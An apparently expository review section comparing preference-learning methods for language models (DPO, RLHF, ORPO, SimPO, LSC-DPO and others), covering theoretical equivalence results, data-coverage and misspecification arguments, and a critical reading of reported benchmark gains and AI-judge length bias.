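Suppose 70% of labelers prefer response A to response B, 30% prefer B, and the model can set $\bar p$ freely for each response. ASFT's preference term is lowest at $\bar p_A=0.7$ and $\bar p_B=0.3$, where the odds ratio is 5.4. ORPO's is lowest at an odds ratio of 2.3, which reproduces the 70% preference. At ASFT's optimum, ORPO's average loss is 0.677, above its minimum of 0.611, and the model is overconfident in A. The two minima still differ when the SFT terms are restored with $\lambda=1$.

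The bound is also of little use here. ASFT's preference term cannot fall below 1.22 on these labels, so the bound can never guarantee an ORPO preference loss below 1.22. That loss is already 0.69 for a model that gives both responses the same score.

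## What proofs say about the equivalence of DPO and RLHF

ASFT and ORPO can have different minima on the same labels. Rafailov and colleagues claimed the opposite for DPO and RLHF, that both lead to the same policy. Their derivation supports the claim under four conditions:

- Labelers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula for some true reward $r^\star$.
- The reward model can represent $r^\star$, and the policy network can represent the resulting optimum $\pi^*$.
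- There are unlimited preference pairs, and they link all the possible responses to a prompt.
- Training finds the minimum of each loss.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the short proof. In RLHF, the reward model recovers $r^\star$ up to a constant for each prompt, and the second stage then maximises the right objective. In DPO, the expected loss on a pair is lowest when the predicted preference equals the rate at which labelers prefer one response to the other. The policy $\pi^*$ achieves this on every pair, so it minimises the total loss.

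The methods can also agree when they are both wrong. Suppose the reward model can represent exactly the functions $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ that DPO's policies can express. Both methods then fit the same functions to the same labels with the same loss, and both find the same one, $\hat r=\beta\log(\hat\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Substituting it into the RLHF objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\beta\log\frac{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi),$$

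which is highest at $\pi=\hat\pi$, the policy DPO had already found. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove this for finite data without a reference policy. With a reference policy, they add the assumption that the policy class contains the unrestricted optimum. Shi and colleagues drop that assumption but return to unlimited data.

Real reward models only roughly match this description. They score a response as a whole, while a policy's log-ratio is a sum over tokens. The reward model and the policy may also differ in size, as they did in InstructGPT.

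### Responses missing from the data

No real dataset has pairs that link every possible response. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) study what can go wrong as a result in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. They prove that, for a fixed dataset and with any reward function and any policy allowed, every policy that RLHF could reach also minimises the DPO loss, but some policies that minimise the DPO loss are ones RLHF could not reach.

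The first half follows from the DPO derivation. Under an optimal RLHF policy, the log-ratios of two responses differ by exactly their reward difference divided by $\beta$, so the policy's DPO loss equals the loss of the reward model it was trained on. If the reward model minimises its loss, the policy also minimises the DPO loss.

For the second half, Xu and colleagues need only three responses and one preference pair, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$.

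| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| RLHF optimum | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$. The loss is zero when $b=0$, for any positive $a$, so the remaining probability can go to $y_3$, which no labeler has judged. RLHF cannot produce this policy, because its optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by some factor, and the reference probability of $y_3$ is zero. Any positive probability on $y_3$ would make the KL penalty infinite.

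The example depends heavily on the reference giving $y_3$ zero probability. A language model's softmax output gives every response some probability. Suppose the reference gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest evenly. The reward model has no data on $y_3$ either. If it rates $y_3$ one point above $y_1$, then at $\beta=0.1$ the RLHF optimum multiplies the odds of $y_3$ against $y_1$ by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and $y_3$ ends up with 98% of the probability. Once the reference gives every response some probability, the two sets in the theorem are the same, because any DPO minimiser is the RLHF optimum for its own implicit reward.

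RLHF and DPO still differ in how much they can raise a response's probability. If the reward model's outputs lie between 0 and $R$, the RLHF optimum can't make any response more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as probable as it was under the reference model. The DPO loss sets no such limit on responses outside the data.

The theorem also doesn't determine which minimiser training will find. If each response had its own adjustable logit (the number that the softmax turns into a probability), a DPO step on this pair would raise the logit of $y_1$, lower that of $y_2$ and leave that of $y_3$ unchanged. Gradient descent would then never raise the probability of $y_3$ to 0.9. In a neural network, the responses share parameters, so training on one pair also changes the logits of other responses. In a toy network that Xu and colleagues trained with DPO, the probability of one response outside the data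 rose from 0.11 to 0.23.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object that the three-response example needs labelers who always agree, which under Bradley-Terry means an infinite difference in reward. But DPO and RLHF can still differ when labelers disagree. If 70% of labelers prefer $y_1$, the DPO loss at $\beta=0.1$ fixes the ratio $a/b$ at about 4,800 and still places no restriction on $y_3$.

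Song and colleagues go on to ask how much of the response space the data must cover. They assume bounded rewards, Bradley-Terry labels and pairs sampled from the reference policy. Their *global coverage* condition requires a constant $C$ such that, for every policy $\pi$ under consideration,

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C.$$

*Local coverage* requires such a bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference. They prove that DPO and IPO need global coverage to guarantee reaching the optimal policy, while local coverage is enough for RLHF.

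The key step in the proof for RLHF is to bound the learned reward's error under a change of distribution. If its average squared error is $e$ on responses from the reference policy, it is at most $Ce$ on responses from $\pi$. RLHF samples from its current policy, so it can measure the KL divergence and keep the policy where $C$ is moderate. DPO computes log-ratios only for responses in the dataset, and its loss has no term that penalizes moving probability to other responses. Song and colleagues show that when coverage is partial, a policy from an offline method can have infinite KL divergence from the reference, even though the method is derived from an objective with a KL penalty.

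Global coverage is close to meaningless as a practical requirement for a language model. Among the $10^{255}$ or more possible texts of fifty tokens, some must have a reference probability below $10^{-255}$. If the policy class includes a model that always writes one of these texts, $C$ exceeds $10^{255}$. Local coverage can also be weak. Song and colleagues calculate that a policy at KL divergence $\varepsilon$ can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to $e^{\varepsilon/\pi(y\mid x)}$. At a divergence of 5 and a response probability of one half, this factor is again 22,000. Their result favours RLHF in principle, but the size of the advantage depends on a constant that nobody knows for a real model.

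Moving probability to unseen responses can be desirable. If both summaries in a pair are poor, a good policy should make both less probable and write something better. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can do this when the network generalises correctly from the pairs to better responses. This is one benign explanation for the fall in the probability of chosen responses that Lambert observed. When the network generalises badly, DPO can instead make poor unseen responses more probable. Their remedy, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on the existing pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from fresh samples. Sampling adds computation that DPO avoids, but HyPO needs no reward model or new labels.

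### When the optimum favours the rejected response

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim to have found a hidden condition in the DPO derivation itself. They take the RLHF optimum for an unrestricted policy and compare its probabilities for the two responses in a pair:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\frac{r^\star(x,y_w)-r^\star(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

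The last term is positive when people prefer $y_w$. But if the reference favours $y_l$ strongly enough, the sum is negative and the RLHF optimum makes the rejected response more probable than the chosen one. Yang and colleagues argue that the optimum's log-ratios can replace the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula only if this never happens. Their theorem is that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the RLHF optimum favours the human-preferred response in every pair. Otherwise, they argue, RLHF settles on the trade-off above, while DPO keeps increasing the policy's advantage over the reference and may stop at a policy that still favours the rejected response.

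The equation is correct, but the theorem looks too strong. In the earlier worked example, the reference log-probabilities were −42 for the chosen response and −29 for the rejected one, so the reference log-ratio is −13. With a true reward difference of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the second term adds 10. The RLHF optimum therefore has a log-ratio of −3 and makes the rejected text about 20 times as probable as the chosen one, so the condition fails. When DPO is fitted to the same preferences, its expected loss is lowest where $\sigma(0.1(\delta+13))=0.73$, because a reward difference of 1 means that 73% of labelers choose $y_w$. Here $\delta$ is the policy's log-ratio between the two responses. The solution is $\delta=-3$, the same as in RLHF.

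So the two methods agree even on a pair that violates the condition. The proof by Shi and colleagues also implies this, because it does not depend on which response the optimum favours. The disagreement that Yang and colleagues report seems to come from comparing RLHF using the true reward with DPO using labels that always favour $y_w$. On such labels DPO would widen the gap without limit, but a reward model trained on them would also widen the gap between its rewards without limit.

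Their account of policies getting stuck is also overstated. They write that the DPO gradient is small when the reference strongly favours the rejected response, but training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so the weight on the gradient is initially 0.5 whichever response the reference favours. For the pair above, the weight falls to 0.21 by the time the two responses are equally probable, which slows training but does not stop it.

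As the condition implies, a strong KL penalty can leave the reference's ordering in place under either method. However, "favours" here means giving a text a higher total probability, and the rejected response in this pair starts far ahead mainly because it is half as long. A policy can write good answers while giving each one a tiny probability. Yang and colleagues propose Constrained Preference Optimization, which adds a constraint that makes the optimum favour the chosen response. RLHF has a different goal, so the method corrects RLHF as much as it corrects DPO.

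### Models too small for the optimum

Even with complete data, the policy network may be unable to express the true reward as a log-ratio. The model is then misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyzes what DPO does in this case.

They assume Bradley-Terry labels in unlimited supply and exact training. Their first result is that DPO then picks the implicit reward $r$ that minimises

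$$\sum_{y,y'} n_{y,y'}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{r^\star}(y\succ y')\,\|\,P_r(y\succ y')\big)$$

for each prompt, summed over prompts. Here $n_{y,y'}$ is the number of comparisons between the two responses, and each $P$ is a Bradley-Terry preference probability. This follows from writing the expected DPO loss as a cross-entropy and subtracting a part that doesn't depend on the policy. If the policy class can express $r^\star$, every term can be zero and the counts $n_{y,y'}$ don't matter. If it can't, DPO has to trade errors on some pairs against errors on others, and the counts decide which errors it accepts.

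Their example has three responses with true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference policy has $\theta=0$, so all three are equally likely. Increasing $\theta$ makes the first response more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely. Decreasing $\theta$ does the reverse.

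Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. Labelers prefer the first 73% of the time, and DPO fits this by setting $\beta\theta=1$, so $\theta=1$ when $\beta=1$.

| | First response | Best response | Third response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 2.42 |

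In this example, DPO learns the most frequent comparison and, through the shared parameter, lowers the probability of the best response. Even with unlimited data, the policy ends up worse than it was before training. RLHF with an accurate reward model cannot make the policy worse, because the starting policy has a KL penalty of zero, so any policy with a higher objective has at least as high an average reward.

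The outcome depends on the mix of comparisons. With equal numbers of all three kinds, DPO moves in the right direction. It moves in the wrong direction once comparisons of the first and third responses are more than about 3.6 times as common as each of the other two kinds, or roughly 65% of the dataset. Such an imbalance is large but plausible, since developers choose which responses to compare for many reasons unrelated to the policy's parameters.

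The reference policy in this example is uniform over three responses, so global coverage holds with $C=3$, but DPO still fails. Coverage can therefore guarantee success only if the policy class is rich enough. Gopalan and colleagues also doubt the counterexample that Song and colleagues use to show that coverage is necessary, because it is unclear whether DPO would ever output the bad policy in it, whereas the bad policy in Gopalan and colleagues' example is the minimiser of the DPO loss.

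Gopalan and colleagues fix the problem with AuxDPO, which adds an auxiliary variable to DPO's implicit reward for each response in the data and restricts these variables to directions that don't affect the RLHF optimum. In the example, the rewards can be shifted to 1, 2 and 0. These equal −0.5 times (1, −1, 0), which the policy can represent, plus (1.5, 1.5, 0), which the auxiliary variables supply. All the comparisons then fit exactly, and the policy moves in the right direction, to $\theta=-1/(2\beta)$.

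They prove that AuxDPO matches RLHF when $\beta$ is large enough to keep the policy very close to the reference. But at $\beta=1$, the RLHF optimum in the example is at about $\theta=-1$, twice as far from the reference as AuxDPO would go. The guarantee is weaker still at $\beta=0.1$, which DPO users often choose.

### Which method wins

Shi and colleagues extend the analysis to the case where the reward model is also too small. They again assume unlimited data and exact training. They judge each policy by the true objective, which is the average of $r^\star$ minus the KL penalty.

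| Reward model can represent $r^\star$ | Policy can represent $\pi^*$ | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Tie, both optimal |
| Yes | No | RLHF, or a tie |
| No | Yes | DPO, or a tie |
| No | No, but both methods can express the same rewards | Tie |
| No | No, and one method can express more rewards | Either |

One construction accounts for both one-sided rows. Two responses have the same high reward and a third has reward zero, but the model's score for the third must always be the average of its scores for the other two. First suppose that the policy has this restriction, so it cannot raise both good responses equally above the bad one. When DPO compares the first good response with the bad one, the update raises the first and lowers the second. Comparing the second with the bad one has the opposite effect, and the two cancel, so DPO stays at the uniform reference. RLHF maximises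 the average reward, so it can favour one of the good responses and reduce the probability of the bad one. With rewards of 12 and 0, $\beta=1$ and the limits that Shi and colleagues put on the policy, RLHF reaches an objective of 9.9 and DPO stays at 8.

If the reward model is restricted instead and the policy is unrestricted, the reward model's best fit gives all three responses the same score, so RLHF has no reward differences to optimise and returns the reference policy. DPO fits the preferences directly and finds $\pi^*$.

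Shi and colleagues prove that fresh samples need not fix DPO's failure in the first case. In their example, an online version of DPO, with a sampler designed to imitate the RLHF objective, still ends at the uniform policy. For the fourth row of the table, however, they construct a case in which online DPO outperforms both standard methods because it can concentrate its limited capacity on responses that the current policy generates.

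They tried to reproduce these conditions with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), treating an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. As the theory predicts, RLHF did better with the perfect reward and the weak policy, and online DPO did better with the weak reward and the full policy. When both were weak, online DPO did better, which they attribute to their particularly weak reward model.

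A developer can't determine from these results which row applies. The strict gaps come from constructed examples with three responses, so they prove that a gap can occur but give no estimate of how often it does in practice or how large it is. A real language model will almost never represent $\pi^*$ exactly, but it may come close enough that the difference has no practical effect. Measuring the distance would require knowing $r^\star$, which nobody knows for human preferences. Freezing half of a small model shows the direction of the effect under a severe restriction, but it does not show that an ordinary 8-billion-parameter policy suffers from it.

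### Limited data and the detour through a reward model

Even if both networks can represent their targets, the policy's target may take more data to learn. Shi and colleagues explain why by looking at single tokens. The optimal policy chooses token $y_t$ with probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,e^{q^\star/\beta}$. For the last token, $q^\star$ is simply the reward of the finished response. For earlier tokens it is

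$$q^\star(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[e^{q^\star(s\mid x,y_{\le t})/\beta}\right],$$

a kind of average over everything the reference policy might write next. A reward model can wait for the finished summary before judging it. A policy has to judge the first word by where it is likely to lead, so its target mixes the reward with the habits of the reference policy.

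They prove this for a constructed task with two-token responses. Each token has $d$ numerical features, and the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of them. The reward model and the policy's logits are both linear in these features, and both can represent their targets. After $n$ comparisons, a suitable reward estimator has a squared error of order $(k\log d)/n$ on the comparisons in the data, while every estimator of the DPO policy has an error of at least order $d/n$ once $n$ is large enough.

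The main step is to fix the parameters for the second token, which reduces the problem to the first. For the first token, the reward still depends on $k$ features, but the policy's target includes the average over possible second tokens, which can depend on all $d$ features. With $d=1000$ and $k=10$, $k\log d$ is about 69, so if the constants are similar, DPO's error is about 14 times as large as RLHF's.

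That figure overstates RLHF's practical advantage, because the estimator with the fast rate must search for the best set of $k$ features, and there are more than $10^{23}$ sets of 10 among 1,000. Shi and colleagues also analyse a computationally feasible method, but its error guarantee is only of order $\sqrt{(k\log d)/n}$. The lower bound for DPO applies when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, or a million comparisons here. At that size, leaving out constants, the feasible method's guarantee is 0.008, compared with 0.001 for DPO. The theorem therefore doesn't establish an advantage for any reward estimator that could be run at this scale. Ordinary reward models use neither method, so they would find the simple structure only if neural network training happens to favour it.

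The experiment that goes with the theorem is more encouraging for RLHF. Shi and colleagues trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same GPT-2 model on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs and compared how well each had learned the preferences. The reward model did better than the DPO policy as the data became scarcer.

Swamy and colleagues had proposed a more general version of this idea to explain why so many comparisons find that RLHF works better than DPO. Those findings are puzzling because a reward model is computed from the preference labels, so it can't contain more information about people's preferences than the labels do. Sampling from the policy adds none either, because the reward model, rather than a person, judges the samples. By this reasoning (the *data processing inequality* in information theory), RLHF can only lose information that DPO has in full.

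They answer that judging a solution is often easier than producing one. A judge of routes through a maze only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the right turn at every cell. If good judges are simple and networks learn simple functions from less data, a dataset too small to determine the policy directly can still be enough to learn an accurate reward model. The second stage of RLHF then computes a policy optimal for this simple reward, whereas DPO has to search among all policies, including many that would be optimal only for very complicated rewards. Information theory limits what an ideal learner could extract from the labels, but a real learner with limited data can gain by searching a smaller set of policies.

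The theorem behind this argument applies to any set of simple rewards. It assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policies for these rewards, and that the log-probabilities of the best-fitting policy among them form one of the simple rewards. RLHF then finds the same policy as a direct method that searches only these optimal policies. The proof repeats the substitution from the start of this section on the smaller set. It doesn't show that human preferences are simple or that a trained reward model will find a simple reward, so both remain hypotheses.

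Swamy and colleagues compared offline and online training on TL;DR summarisation with the Pythia open models. They used DPO to optimise both, to rule out differences between DPO and PPO. The offline version trained on the human pairs. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and paired the best with the worst. The reward model was trained on the same human pairs and started from the same SFT model as the policy. The online version still did better when GPT-4o judged the summaries, and a round of online training also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO. Adding prompts until the online dataset was nearly three times as large barely helped, which is evidence against the gain coming simply from more training pairs.

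They also found that reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as larger ones. This fits the idea that judging a summary is relatively simple. But Shi and colleagues read some of the same results as evidence that the policy network is too small to represent its optimum, and the experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations. Testing with more labels could, because the gap should close as the dataset grows if it is caused by limited data, but not if the policy is too small.

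## The gains reported by the papers that introduced each method

The proofs don't establish how large the difference between two methods is in a trained language model. Most published measurements come from the papers that introduced the methods, whose authors chose the starting model, the data, the judge and the baselines. Such a paper can show that a method works in one training setup, but it rarely shows that the loss function caused the gain.

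### Six claims and their conditions

Five of the claims below date from 2023 and 2024 and concern models that newer ones have since overtaken. Rafailov and colleagues reported that human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) claimed that its method matched or beat DPO without needing preference pairs. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reported better results than DPO on two of the usual chat benchmarks.

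The sixth claim comes from *LSC-DPO* (October 2026), in which Qu, Han and colleagues try to keep DPO's gradient weight from shrinking during training. Their method measures the average gap, multiplied by $\beta$, on every batch. It lowers $\beta$ when the result exceeds a target of about 0.4 and raises $\beta$ when the result falls short, so the weight stays near 0.40.

| Method | Headline result | Starting model | Preference data | Judge | Rival |
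|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preferred in 58% of comparisons | SFT model for summaries | Human choices between Reddit summaries | People | PPO |
| KTO | As good as DPO or better | Pythia and Llama models, 1 to 30 billion parameters | Public preference datasets | GPT-4 | DPO on the same data |
| ORPO | 12.2% raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral 7B without separate SFT | UltraFeedback | GPT-4 Turbo | Chat models released by other groups |
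| SimPO | 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Mistral 7B after SFT | UltraFeedback | GPT-4 Turbo | DPO, with three values of $\beta$ and four learning rates |
| ASFT | Better scores on MT-Bench and on word overlap with reference answers | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback and a dialogue dataset | GPT-4, plus the overlap count | DPO and ORPO |
| LSC-DPO | 3.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Llama 3 8B after SFT | UltraFeedback | GPT-4 Turbo | DPO, with five values of $\beta$ and one learning rate |

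No two rows match in every column. ORPO's 12.2% is a score, not a gain over DPO, and Hong and colleagues compare it with the scores of chat models that other groups had trained on other data. ASFT's result builds on tuning that Meta never fully disclosed, so the test partly measures Meta's work.

UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts and responses with ratings from GPT-4, appears in four of the six rows. Versions of GPT-4 also judge most of the tests, so a model can score higher by learning to produce responses that GPT-4 models favor, whether or not people prefer them.

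The claims also conflict. Meng and colleagues trained KTO and ORPO as baselines for SimPO in four set-ups, and both had a lower length-controlled win rate than plain DPO in all four. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO scored 40.3%, KTO 33.1% and ORPO 28.5%. This doesn't refute the KTO paper, which used different models and data and a different optimizer, but it does show that KTO's reported parity with DPO depends on the training set-up.

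### SimPO's lead over DPO

Meng and colleagues documented their SimPO comparison well and kept adding to it after publication. In each set-up, they trained every method from the same checkpoint for one pass over the same preference pairs, in batches of 128.

The set-ups differ in where the model and the pairs come from. For the "base" versions, Meng and colleagues did their own SFT on UltraChat, a public dialogue dataset, and used the existing UltraFeedback responses. For the "instruct" versions, they took chat models released by Mistral and Meta, sampled five new responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and used a small reward model, PairRM, to pick the best and the worst. In July 2024 they repeated the Llama instruct experiment with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, and in September they added Google's Gemma 2.

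| Set-up | SimPO's lead, length-controlled | Lead, raw win rate | Lead on Arena-Hard | Length of its AlpacaEval answers against DPO's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 6.4 | 8.3 | 6.2 | +26% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 5.3 | 9.9 | 4.7 | +21% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 3.8 | 4.8 | 7.5 | +13% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 4.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 | −3% |
| The same with ArmoRM labels | 5.5 | 0.0 | 1.3 | −11% |
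| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | 4.6 | Not reported | 0.2 | Not reported |

The leads in the first column are fairly steady. In the first four rows, where Meng and colleagues give error estimates, the leads are about two to four standard errors if the two models' errors are independent. The estimates account for the choice of test prompts but not for the variation from retraining the same model.

SimPO's lead is less consistent on Arena-Hard, where it is several points on the three weaker starting models and little or nothing on the others. On MT-Bench, which uses a ten-point scale, the two methods never differ by more than 0.3 points, and Meng and colleagues consider the test too coarse to separate them. They also concede that the algorithms differ less when the starting model is strong and the preference data are good.

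The SimPO paper warns that earlier work may have underestimated how much tuning the baselines need. Its experiments tried the same four learning rates for every method. They also tried three values of $\beta$ for DPO, for 12 combinations, and two values of $\beta$ and six margins for SimPO, for 48. A method with more attempts has an advantage when only its best score is reported, even if all the settings are equally good. If each score had an independent error of 1.2 points, the best of 48 would beat the best of 12 by about 0.7 points on average, which is too little to explain SimPO's lead.

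The range of $\beta$ is a bigger worry. The lowest value that Meng and colleagues list for DPO is 0.01. Qu and colleagues later ran DPO on Llama 3 8B at several values and got a length-controlled win rate of 8.7% at $\beta=0.1$, 10.4% at 0.05 and 19.2% at 0.01. They also stopped at 0.01, where the win rate was still rising steeply, so DPO's best setting may be below the range of both searches.

### Where the lead comes from

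Meng and colleagues attribute SimPO's success to the match between its score and the way a model generates text. DPO trains the ratio of the model's probabilities to the reference policy's, but generation uses only the model's own probabilities. In their DPO runs, mean log-probability misranked about half of the training pairs that the DPO score ranked correctly. SimPO uses mean log-probability as its score, so the two rankings always agree.

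A later experiment by Meng and colleagues casts doubt on this explanation. They tested SimPO's two additions separately in DPO. Dividing DPO's log-ratio by the response length raised its length-controlled win rate on the Mistral base model from 15.1% to 21.0%, compared with 21.5% for SimPO. This version of DPO still uses the reference policy, so the gap almost disappeared even though the mismatch remained. In this set-up, SimPO's 6.4-point gain over DPO comes mostly from length normalisation.

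On the Mistral instruct model, the same change lowered DPO's score from 26.8% to 21.7%. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the preference pairs. Chosen responses tend to be longer than rejected ones in the base data, but the lengths are similar in the instruct data. Adding a margin to DPO had no effect on the base model's score and lowered the instruct model's by almost four points.

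Removing parts of SimPO also gave mixed results. Without length normalisation it fell below DPO on both Mistral models, and on the base model its answers became long and repetitive. Without the margin it lost 4.7 points on the base model but only 1.2 on the instruct model. So no single part explains SimPO's lead in every set-up, and the part that matters most depends on the data.

The learning rate can matter more than the loss function. Users of the released Llama 3 models trained with SimPO complained that the models had become worse at arithmetic and general knowledge. Meng and colleagues investigated by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct at three learning rates.

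| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Grade-school arithmetic | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO, learning rate $4\times10^{-7}$ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO, learning rate $5\times10^{-7}$ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, learning rate $10^{-6}$ (released) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Doubling the learning rate from $5\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ raised SimPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by 9.1 points, more than its lead over DPO in any set-up, but lowered its arithmetic score by almost 20 points. At the lower rate, SimPO scored 44.6% on AlpacaEval 2, below the 48.2% DPO scored after training on the same pairs. That comparison is unfair to SimPO, because DPO also damaged the model's arithmetic. On a separate version of the arithmetic test, with worked examples in the prompt, DPO scored 54.5% and SimPO 55.7%, while the starting model scored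 68.7%. Still, these results show that choosing a setting by chat score alone can favour one that makes the model worse at something else.

Adding an SFT term to SimPO restored most of the lost arithmetic accuracy, bringing it to 64.1%, but cut the AlpacaEval score to 41.4%. Gemma 2 was much less sensitive. SimPO raised its chat scores at all three learning rates tested and hardly changed its arithmetic accuracy. Meng and colleagues could not explain why the two models differ.

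The SimPO paper also reports results from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous answers. In September 2024, its Gemma model ranked 25th, compared with 36th for the original Gemma model, and first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. This result is valuable because people did the judging. However, it supports the whole recipe of new samples, ArmoRM labels and SimPO training, and doesn't show whether users would have liked the DPO version less.

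### The same recipe in another group's hands

Qu and colleagues followed the SimPO training recipe and compared their new method with methods including DPO and SimPO. Their results on Llama 3 8B are therefore an informal replication of one of the base set-ups.

| Method | Meng and colleagues | Qu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| DPO | 18.2 | 19.2 |
| R-DPO | 17.6 | 19.5 |
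| SimPO | 22.0 | 19.7 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 16.9 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| ORPO | 12.2 | 6.4 |

These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. R-DPO is DPO with a penalty on length. SimPO's lead over DPO falls from 3.8 points in the first column to 0.5 in the second. ORPO's score is double the SFT model's in the first column but slightly below it in the second. On a newer model, Qwen3 8B, SimPO was 0.4 points behind DPO.

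The second column is not necessarily more accurate than the first. Qu and colleagues used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ for all methods, whereas Meng and colleagues searched for the best rate for each method and settled on $6\times10^{-7}$ for SimPO in this set-up. A shared learning rate favours whichever method it happens to suit. In both papers, the top score went to the method the paper introduced. SimPO scored highest among the methods Meng and colleagues tried, and LSC-DPO scored highest for Qu and colleagues, with 22.7%.

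Other papers have repeated SimPO's reported lead. *MDPO* (2025), which introduces a DPO variant for mathematics, describes SimPO as significantly outperforming DPO and other variants. *SimPER* (Xiao et al.) also reports an advantage, of up to 5.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, for a still simpler loss with no tunable settings.

In January 2026, the survey by Raheja and Pochhi still said that SimPO "consistently outperforms DPO" and recommended it as the default for most practitioners. The survey cites only the SimPO paper for this claim and adds no evidence of its own. Its table gives Llama 3 8B a length-controlled win rate of 25.1% with DPO and 31.5% with SimPO, but these figures match none of the Llama set-ups that Meng and colleagues reported. The table also shows SimPO improving the model's arithmetic slightly over SFT, from 72.1% to 73.9%, whereas in the original experiments arithmetic scores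 fell by about 15 points on the base model and 18 on the instruct model.

### How the baseline sets the size of a gain

Qu and colleagues report that LSC-DPO scores 3.5 points higher than DPO on Llama 3 8B. To their credit, they compared it with the best DPO setting they had, $\beta=0.01$. When both methods start from 0.1, Rafailov and colleagues' default, LSC-DPO scores 19.1% and DPO 8.7%, a gain of 10.4 points. Across the five values of $\beta$ that Qu and colleagues tried, DPO's own score varied by 12.6 points, several times the improvement they claim for LSC-DPO.

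Qu and colleagues also tuned the new method, trying eight values for the target of the scaled gap on each model. The results they feature use a target of 0.40 for Llama and 0.35 for Qwen, which also gave the best AlpacaEval score in each sweep. If the two targets were swapped, the gain over DPO would fall from 3.5 points to 1.7 on Llama and from 4.9 to 1.7 on Qwen. The standard error of a single score is 1.0 to 1.2 points, so a gain of 1.7 could easily be noise.

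They write that an earlier study on a separate dialogue dataset had narrowed the target to between 0.35 and 0.45, and that the AlpacaEval sweep was only a sensitivity check. This limits the problem, but how large the gain looks still depends on the value chosen within that range.

Their comparison with fixed schedules is better evidence. They trained DPO while changing $\beta$ along three preset curves, each starting and ending at the same values as in the LSC-DPO run. These versions scored between 19.1% and 20.3%, compared with 22.7% for LSC-DPO. Changing $\beta$ over time is therefore not enough to produce the gain, and adjusting it in response to the measured gap seems to help in this recipe. The comparison isolates one part of the method, but it covers only one model and one dataset.

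### What AI judges reward

A method can raise its score from an AI judge without improving the answers, for example by making them longer. On the Mistral instruct model, CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization) beat SimPO on Arena-Hard by 22.6% to 21.0%, with answers about 50% longer. Meng and colleagues suspected that the test, which had no length penalty, favoured long answers. On AlpacaEval 2, correcting for length lowered CPO's score from 28.8% to 23.8%.

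Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) introduced the correction in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices, with three inputs: which model wrote the answer, how much longer it is than the baseline's answer, and how difficult the instruction is. They then set the length difference to zero and average the predicted win probabilities. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

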